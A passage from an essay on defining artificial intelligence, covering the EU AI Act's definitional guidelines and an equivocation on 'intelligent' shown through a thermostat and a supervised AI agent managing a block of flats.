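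The boundary is less clear than the table suggests. The guidelines list search methods among the techniques of AI, but they exclude the chess program, which searches through possible moves. By that standard Deep Blue might not have been an AI system, although it beat the world champion. The guidelines also include early medical expert systems, whose rules came from doctors, even though recital 12 excludes systems whose rules were defined only by people. The difference must be that an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, but a search through chess positions arguably does that too. Oddly, the guidelines also treat long-established use as a sign that a system only does basic data processing, although how long a method has been used doesn't change how it works.

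The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained that the European Commission's guidelines were unclear as soon as the draft appeared, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission promises to update the guidelines as new cases arise. In the final text, it also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no complete list of AI systems is possible. That flexibility may be sensible when the technology changes quickly, but it makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether the AI Act applies to its product.

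A law based on the inclusive view would cover every lever and door hinge, so legislators would need a second definition to pick out the machines they wanted to regulate, and courts would argue about that one. The definition in the EU AI Act identifies which systems to regulate and doesn't settle which systems are intelligent. It doesn't give AI systems moral status either, since the Act protects the health, safety and rights of people.

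### An argument that changes its meaning

The inclusive view causes most confusion when somebody uses "intelligent" in its widest sense in one step of an argument and in a narrower sense in the next. Suppose a property manager uses an old thermostat and a new AI agent to help run a block of flats, and calls both intelligent. The agent is a language model that can read the maintenance records, write to contractors, pay their bills and investigate unfamiliar faults.

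Before going on holiday in January, the manager reasons as follows:

1. The thermostat is intelligent.
2. An intelligent system can work out what to do when something unexpected happens.
3. So the thermostat can look after the heating by itself.

The furnace then runs out of fuel, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, and the pipes freeze. Step 1 is true only if "intelligent" means turning an input into an action, while Step 2 is plausible only if it means able to solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems. No single meaning makes both steps true, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

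The same change of meaning can also make a capable system seem harmless. After the holiday, the manager decides how closely to supervise the agent:

1. The agent turns inputs into actions, so it is intelligent just as the thermostat is.
2. Nobody needs to supervise an intelligent system like the thermostat's every payment and message.
3. So nobody needs to supervise the agent's.

Step 1 is true in the inclusive sense of "intelligent". But people can leave a thermostat unsupervised because it can do only one thing, while the agent can do many, including things the manager hasn't thought of. The agent needs supervision because of its broad problem-solving ability, which the inclusive sense leaves out.

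In both cases, the mistake becomes obvious if the manager replaces "intelligent" with what it means in each step. The premises of the first argument are then that the thermostat turns an input into an action, and that a system able to solve many unfamiliar problems can cope with surprises. Hardly anyone would conclude from these that the thermostat can cope with surprises.

Published arguments can make a similar jump. In his lecture on artificial intelligence, Abraham discusses a study in which bees managed a complex task, and objects to the conclusion that people may therefore need a new moral attitude towards bees. He says that a definition meant for measuring performance can't establish what kind of creature a bee is. The argument is missing a step whether or not intelligence requires free judgement, as he believes it does. That step might be that animals which solve problems of this kind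 are probably conscious. It is reasonable to investigate this claim in bees, but the fact that they turn inputs into actions doesn't support it.

Seth's essay contains a milder case. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, which excludes the thermostat and the lever. He later writes that AI systems can reasonably be said to have some form of intelligence because "they can certainly do things", but so can a lever. His conclusion is still right, though better evidence for it is that the best models can learn unfamiliar games without instructions.
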